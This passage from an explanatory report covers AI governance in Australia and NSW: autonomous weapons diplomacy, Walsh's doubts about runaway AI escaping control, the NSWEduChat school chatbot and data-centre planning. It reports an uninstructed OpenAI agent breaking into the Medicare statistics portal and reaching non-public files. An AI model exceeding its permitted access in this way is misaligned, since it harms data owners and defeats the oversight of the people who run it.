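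Verification is a more serious difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update. Walsh points to the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995. It has no inspection system, yet arms companies do not openly sell these lasers and armies do not field them. He thinks a ban on autonomous weapons could work the same way, by making them shameful to sell or use. The comparison is limited, because armies lost very little by giving up blinding lasers. Autonomy is worth much more to them, since an autonomous drone can keep operating when the enemy jams its radio link.

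States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the laser ban. They agreed on guiding principles in 2019 but have not produced a treaty. They work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026, which was also the deadline for the convention's expert group to finish its work.

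Walsh disagrees with people who expect an AI system to improve itself rapidly until it escapes human control, one of the main ways they fear AI could cause human extinction. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argued that thinking faster is not the same as thinking better, since a dog that thought much faster would still not play chess, and that each improvement in intelligence may be harder to find than the last. These are reasons to doubt a sudden runaway, but they show only that it may not happen, as the paper's title indicates. They have little bearing on a slower loss of control, which would worry many of the same people. Despite his doubts about a runaway, Walsh is not relaxed about AI companies, as a federal committee found in October 2026.

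### Trust and governance at the University of Sydney

The University of Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, which the media scholar Terry Flew helps to lead, works mainly on media, public trust and regulation. The university also belongs to a national research centre on automated decision-making (ADM), based at RMIT University in Melbourne. Researchers from the national centre produced the Ombudsman's count of ADM systems.

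Timothy Koskie, a researcher at the Sydney centre, studied which news outlets people see when they ask an AI assistant for the news. Over about a month, he ran seven prompts that Microsoft's Copilot had suggested, with Copilot set up for an Australian user, and recorded the sources in more than 400 summaries. Only about a fifth linked to an Australian outlet. The rest relied largely on American and European ones.

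The prompts did not ask for Australian news, so some preference for international outlets was unsurprising. Other assistants may behave differently. But an assistant that knows its user is in Australia could reasonably include more local reporting. If people read only the summary, an outlet without a link loses the visit and the advertising income from it.

### Which AI should a national law cover?

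The Human Technology Institute's model law is based on the view that a risky technology needs its own legislation. A Senate committee took a similar view of AI as a whole. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The committee also wanted the law to list general-purpose models, including LLMs, as high risk.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, disagreed. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it warned that badly designed rules could stifle AI, and recommended relying on existing laws and adding technology-specific ones only as a last resort. The Revenue NSW case partly supports both sides. The automated garnishee orders were unlawful under existing law, but the Ombudsman made its formal findings eight years after the orders began.

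The government had committed to using existing laws to regulate AI, but in July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards in a speech at the University of Sydney. Legislation was expected in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). The federal Office of AI, which is responsible for designing the standards, initially focused mainly on large data centres and copyright (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Office of AI*). On 20 August, both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*).

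Three weeks later the government learned of a breach. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching health statistics had got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with data on the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed the department responsible about it twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to White in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. Nobody had instructed the agent to break in. It reached non-public files as well as public ones. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

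Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after the email. OpenAI was slow, and the emails and texts behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra too.

In early October the committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and described new internal measures. Staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. Kwon also said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

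Walsh wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that he was disappointed committee members had not asked a few harder questions. When he appeared before the committee himself on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026).

By then the committee had sent its early advice to the prime minister. Its letter of 12 October recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to give security agencies early access to new ones. The committee also asked the government to review the protections on its own data. Walsh gave evidence at the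 hearing nine days after the letter, too late to influence it. The government may have had more influence. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference.

On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator to enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, identify and manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents to the government, including model behaviour that developers did not intend. Companies that broke the rules would face financial penalties, but the government did not say how large.

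A duty to report incidents quickly would address the twelve-week silence if the company notices the incident. The committee's proposal to put outside experts inside companies would help more when a company doesn't notice an incident or has reasons to play down what it finds. The government also accepted the recommendations of a separate inquiry into the breach, including possible changes to criminal law. It is still unclear whether the agent's intrusion broke any Australian law.

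The committee's final report followed in late November with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet. The committee backed the regulator and asked for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee also wanted AI companies to pay Australian creators whose work they use for training, with penalties for those that do not, and employers to consult staff before introducing AI tools. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that it supported training frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions on the companies.

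The government presented the regulator as a response to the breach, and there is no clear sign that any of the Sydney proposals shaped it. The regulator's frontier standards apply to the companies behind the most capable AI models, whereas the model law would apply to anyone who uses facial recognition. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces with an ordinary commercial product and Revenue NSW's garnishee system would both fall outside the frontier standards. Existing privacy and administrative law would still have to cover them.

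## The public-school chatbot and the data centres

While the federal government works on its law for AI companies, the NSW Government has built a chatbot for its public schools and encouraged companies to build data centres. These house the computers that run AI and most other online services.

### A chatbot for pupils from Year 5

Every Australian state and territory except South Australia at first banned AI in schools, according to South Australia's Department for Education (2025). The bans could not stop pupils using ChatGPT at home. The NSW Department of Education built its own tool, NSWEduChat. The NSW Government's *NSW to roll out purpose-built AI education tool* gives two reasons: pupils can learn to use AI while the department filters the content and keeps their data secure, and they all get access to the same tool.

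NSWEduChat is meant to respond to pupils with questions that help them work out the answer, whereas a general chatbot will usually write the essay or solve the equation if asked. If a pupil types in 3x + 5 = 20, for example, NSWEduChat's reply should start with a question about what to do with the 5, before anything about x. It also filters content and restricts some topics. According to Data.NSW, a government website, the tool runs in the department's own cloud environment in Sydney and aligns with the state's AI Assessment Framework.

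The department gave the chatbot to staff and pupils at 16 schools in the first term of 2024 and expanded to 50 schools in the second. All teachers had access by October 2024. Pupils in Years 5 to 12, roughly 10 to 18 years old, got it on 14 October 2025. South Australia was due to open its own chatbot, EdChat, to all public high schools one day earlier, although iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* called the NSW release the first system-wide deployment for students. NSW went further than South Australia by including the last two years of primary school.

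### Time saved and things learned

Most of the published results are about teachers' time. Government News reported that, during the trial, some teachers said the tool cut their administrative work by more than an hour a week. Martin Graham, a deputy secretary of the department, later put the saving at 90 minutes a week for teachers and principals in *AI Is in Every NSW Public School Classroom*. He also said half of teachers had used the tool, across 2,197 schools.

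These estimates come from people who use the tool, and a teacher who found it useless would probably have stopped using it. "Have used it" could also include teachers who tried it only once. The saving is plausible because chatbots are good at drafting newsletters and adapting worksheets, but multiplying 90 minutes by the number of teachers in the state would overstate the total.

None of this evidence shows whether pupils learn more, and there seems to be no published evaluation of learning. The NSW Department of Education set up the trial to understand the effects of AI on "teaching and learning", but it expanded the trial citing feedback that teachers worked more efficiently and schools used the tool a lot. South Australia commissioned an independent report on EdChat's first full year, but it covered how students and staff used the tool.

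The department had a good opportunity to find out, because for more than a year pupils in 50 schools had the chatbot and pupils in some 2,100 others did not. It could still compare the two groups' results in the national literacy and numeracy tests that pupils sit in Years 5, 7 and 9. The comparison would need care, because the trial schools may have been unusually keen on technology, but it would be better evidence than a survey.

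Parents may also object to the records. The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* says the tool keeps every question a child asks and every answer, along with the child's name or a user number. The department says this helps to personalise learning and that the data is secure. That is a fair answer to parents worried about an overseas company holding the data, but less so to those who would prefer that nobody kept a record of what their child types.

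Another worry is that pupils will let a chatbot do their thinking. The department's guiding questions are a sensible response, but a pupil who tires of them can ask a free chatbot at home for the essay. The department also warns parents, in *Student use of NSWEduChat*, that generative AI may not always be accurate. A pupil who is still learning a subject will find it hard to notice mistakes.

### Why so many data centres are in Sydney

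Data centre operators like to build near their customers, and many of Australia's banks, large companies and government agencies are in Sydney. Several of the undersea cables that connect the country to the rest of the world also land there. Business NSW's *Submission on the NSW Inquiry into Data Centres* (2026) calls the state Australia's leading data centre market, centred in Sydney. A committee of the state's upper house, which spent most of 2026 studying the industry, found that commercial decisions and existing infrastructure, rather than state planning, had largely determined where the centres went.

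The committee counted 312 data centres in Australia, about 90 of them in NSW, according to EconoTimes' *NSW Panel Urges Water-Cost Reform, Drops Two Moratorium Proposals* (2026). The NSW Government's *NSW Data Centre Guidelines* (2026) puts the number operating in the state at around 60, because earlier counts included some projects built in stages more than once. Even 90 is a little under 30% of the national total, and NSW has slightly more than 30% of Australia's people. These counts don't measure size, though, and the new centres are very large. In July 2026 the state was considering 19 major projects worth $50.3 billion.

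Data centres use about 5% of the electricity that NSW takes from the grid. The national market operator, AEMO, expects their share to reach 11% by 2030. About 7 gigawatts of coal-fired power is due to close over the same period. Greens NSW's *NSW Parliamentary Committee to Scrutinise Data Centre Boom in Nation-First Inquiry* gives a steeper forecast for water, with data centres' share of Sydney's supply rising from less than 1% to 25% by 2035.

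Much of the proposed growth will never happen. Developers often apply for power connections at several sites but build at one, or apply before they have any tenants. Oxford Economics, which prepared AEMO's data centre forecast, estimates that six of every seven megawatts requested are such "phantom demand", and energy utilities expect about 20% of applications to proceed. The state government says water forecasts need to treat phantom demand as energy forecasts do, so the 25% figure may well be too high.

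### Glendenning and Lane Cove

A 235-megawatt (MW) data centre at Glendenning, in western Sydney, has been approved. Its three five-storey buildings will replace three warehouses on a 10.4-hectare site, at an estimated cost of $2.17 billion. Telecompaper's *AWS-linked Sydney data centre development approved at 235 MW* cites reports that it is for Amazon Web Services, though the application names another company.

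The property developer Goodman planned a much smaller data centre in Lane Cove, on Sydney's north side. The 90 MW centre would have cost $1.2 billion and stood 20 metres from the nearest home. Residents, members of a school community and the local council opposed it. In September 2026 Goodman told the federal parliament's AI committee that it would decide by the end of the year whether to go ahead, but it withdrew the application less than a week later.

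Goodman's letter to the planning department gave changing federal and state policy and the community's views as its reasons. Lane Cove's deputy mayor, Rochelle Flood, credited "sustained community pressure". Both are probably right. Information Age's *Controversial Sydney data centre plan scrapped* (2026) explains that the federal government had just published a consultation paper suggesting a possible minimum distance between data centres and homes or schools, which would clearly have excluded a site 20 metres from a house. Goodman is still building a centre of the same capacity in an industrial part of Artarmon, the next suburb, so the location seems to have mattered more than the capacity.

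In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with NextDC, an Australian data centre operator, about a campus at Eastern Creek in western Sydney. Such a memorandum records what the parties hope to do, and it is unclear how far the project has progressed since.

Some of the largest proposals are now outside Sydney. AirTrunk wants to build a 540 MW data centre on a former aluminium smelter site at Kurri Kurri, in the Hunter region north of Sydney. Another company has proposed a $10 billion data centre and battery on mining land nearby.

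### What the state asks of developers

The government published its guidelines on 17 August 2026. Its case for building data centres is that they already support payments, communications and air traffic control, that keeping data in Australia keeps it under Australian law, and that no other industry could pay for as much new renewable power and recycled water. It also worries that investors can easily go elsewhere. Business NSW makes a similar argument about productivity and growth. Jobs are a weaker argument, because the government says the largest opportunity for workers is in construction, which is temporary.

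Developers who meet the guidelines get a quicker decision. The government promises to assess their applications in no more than 75 days "in state government hands", which excludes the time a developer spends answering questions or revising its plans. Before that, officials have up to two months to tell the developer what its environmental studies must cover. Even a faultless application could spend more than four months with the government, in addition to the time needed for the studies.

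The guidelines contain 17 measures. One sets a limit of 1.25 on power usage effectiveness, which is a centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At that limit, a centre uses 25 units of energy on cooling and everything else for every 100 its computers use. Centres that use little water may go up to 1.3, because cooling without water generally takes more electricity. Under another measure, centres should be able to cut their grid use by 25% of their average load for up to two hours, by delaying some computing or using batteries but not by running diesel generators. Ireland is much stricter, and requires large new centres to have enough generation or storage nearby to meet their peak demand.

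The renewable power measure matters most for other customers' electricity bills. From its fourth year, a data centre should have contracts for as much new renewable energy as it uses, averaged over a year. At least 40% should come from wind, and the contracts should include some storage. The contracts must last at least ten years and support projects that have not yet had a final investment decision, so that the centre adds to the supply instead of using up existing supply.

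A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW could cover its annual electricity use by contracting 300 MW of wind and solar farms, which on average produce about a third of their capacity. The farms would produce far more than the centre needs on a sunny, windy afternoon but almost nothing on a still night, when the centre would run on whatever the grid has, including coal and gas. The guidelines would require 75 MW of four-hour storage, or 300 megawatt-hours, which equals three hours of the centre's use.

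Greens NSW's *NSW Data Centre guidelines a tech-bro concierge service* (2026) objects that none of this is mandatory and that there is no enforcement or public reporting. The first point is correct, since a developer that doesn't meet the measures can still apply and loses only the promise of speed. The second is too strong, because planning approvals will require developers to keep the commitments in their environmental statements and the planning department will monitor compliance, although this will achieve little where a developer has committed to little.

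The guidelines are also partly a stopgap while the government changes the rules. It accepts that existing regulation cannot manage the industry's growth, and for now asks developers to sign agreements that protect other customers from the cost of new power lines and pipes. It has consulted on the energy reforms, and the state's pricing tribunal is reviewing what data centres pay for water.

Two reports described by Hannam (2026) in *Cost to data centres of BYO renewables is "negligible"* found that requiring data centres to bring their own renewable supply would add only marginally to their costs. Without such a rule, households could face $3 billion in higher bills.

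### The inquiry and the moratorium

The upper house committee began its inquiry in January 2026 and tabled its report on 5 November, after 143 submissions and five public hearings. It made 26 recommendations and went further than the guidelines on several points.

The committee wanted data centres to run on 100% renewable energy matched hour by hour, which would close the gap left by annual averaging. This would be harder and more expensive, because the centre in the example above would need enough storage, or enough wind power from elsewhere, to run through the night.

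It also asked for a public register of proposed and approved centres that lists each one's expected electricity and water use and whether it complies with the guidelines. The guidelines currently let developers give their forecasts to the government in confidence. The register would help residents and anyone trying to work out how much of the demand is phantom.

The committee also recommended that planners consider cumulative effects. They now assess projects one at a time, so five neighbouring data centres could each be approved and together overload a substation or a water main. The committee reportedly also wanted liability for AI models to extend to the data centres that host them. An operator that rents out space may not know what its tenants' models are doing, so such a law would have to specify what the operator could reasonably have known or prevented.

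The committee did not recommend a moratorium. Its chair, Abigail Boyd of the Greens, wrote in her foreword, "We need a moratorium on new AI data centre approvals." But the members voted to remove proposals for a state moratorium and for NSW to seek a national pause, each time by 6 votes to 1 with Boyd the only dissenter. The NSW Parliament's *Data centres* (2026) lists the other members as three from Labor, which governs the state, two from the opposition Liberals and one independent. Some outlets attributed Boyd's call to the whole inquiry, including the Hunter radio station 2NM in *Inquiry calls for moratorium on new AI data centre approvals* (Smith, 2026).

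Boyd has support outside the committee. Solaye Snider of Greenpeace told the inquiry that there was not enough renewable energy for the largest projects, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Concerns over Australia's data centre boom*, and a Lane Cove residents' group also asked for a moratorium. Councils have urged governments to halt developments until national standards exist. The Point's *Developer’s legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development* reported an allegation, made to a Senate inquiry, that NSW officials skipped consultation with key agencies on a data centre and gas power station after the developer threatened to sue.

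A pause would give the state time to finish its rules before it approves buildings that will last for decades, but it could last much longer than intended. The committee's report cites Ireland, where a de facto pause on new grid connections began in 2021 and a new policy did not come until 2025. A short pause tied to the national standards would be easier to defend, especially as the federal government now plans to introduce legislation for them by the end of 2026. The NSW Government has to respond to the inquiry by 5 February 2027, seven weeks before a state election.

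### Queensland, and what hosting brings

Operators have alternatives to Sydney, including Queensland. Anthropic is backing a project planned in the state, and a developer there has proposed what would be the largest data centre in Australia. But data centres face local opposition in Queensland too. Stafford (2026) reported in *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash* that on 1 December 2026 the state froze the developer's proposal for 60 days to examine its impact further. The freeze is much narrower than Boyd's moratorium because it stops one project for two months.

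The two states also seem to differ on power. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had wanted data centres to use only renewable energy, but Queensland was pleased with the result of his August meeting with the state premiers. In *Queensland's satisfaction suggests Albanese may have caved on renewables-only approach*, Hannam (2026) took this as a sign that he might have given way. If the national rules are weaker than the NSW guidelines, developers will have a reason to compare states.

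Winning that competition would not by itself bring AI research to Sydney. A data centre in Glendenning can run a model that people in San Francisco designed, trained and tested, and the local staff may have no part in that work. Researchers need access to the machines. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission on the NSW Parliament Inquiry into data centres* (2026) makes the related point that data centres must come with high-performance computing systems to support work such as climate modelling and drug design.

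According to Telecompaper, the federal AI committee has recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use. This could give Australian researchers a share of the capacity the country hosts. The NSW guidelines are less demanding: they encourage developers to help build local research, but the only measure under that heading is about buying from local suppliers.
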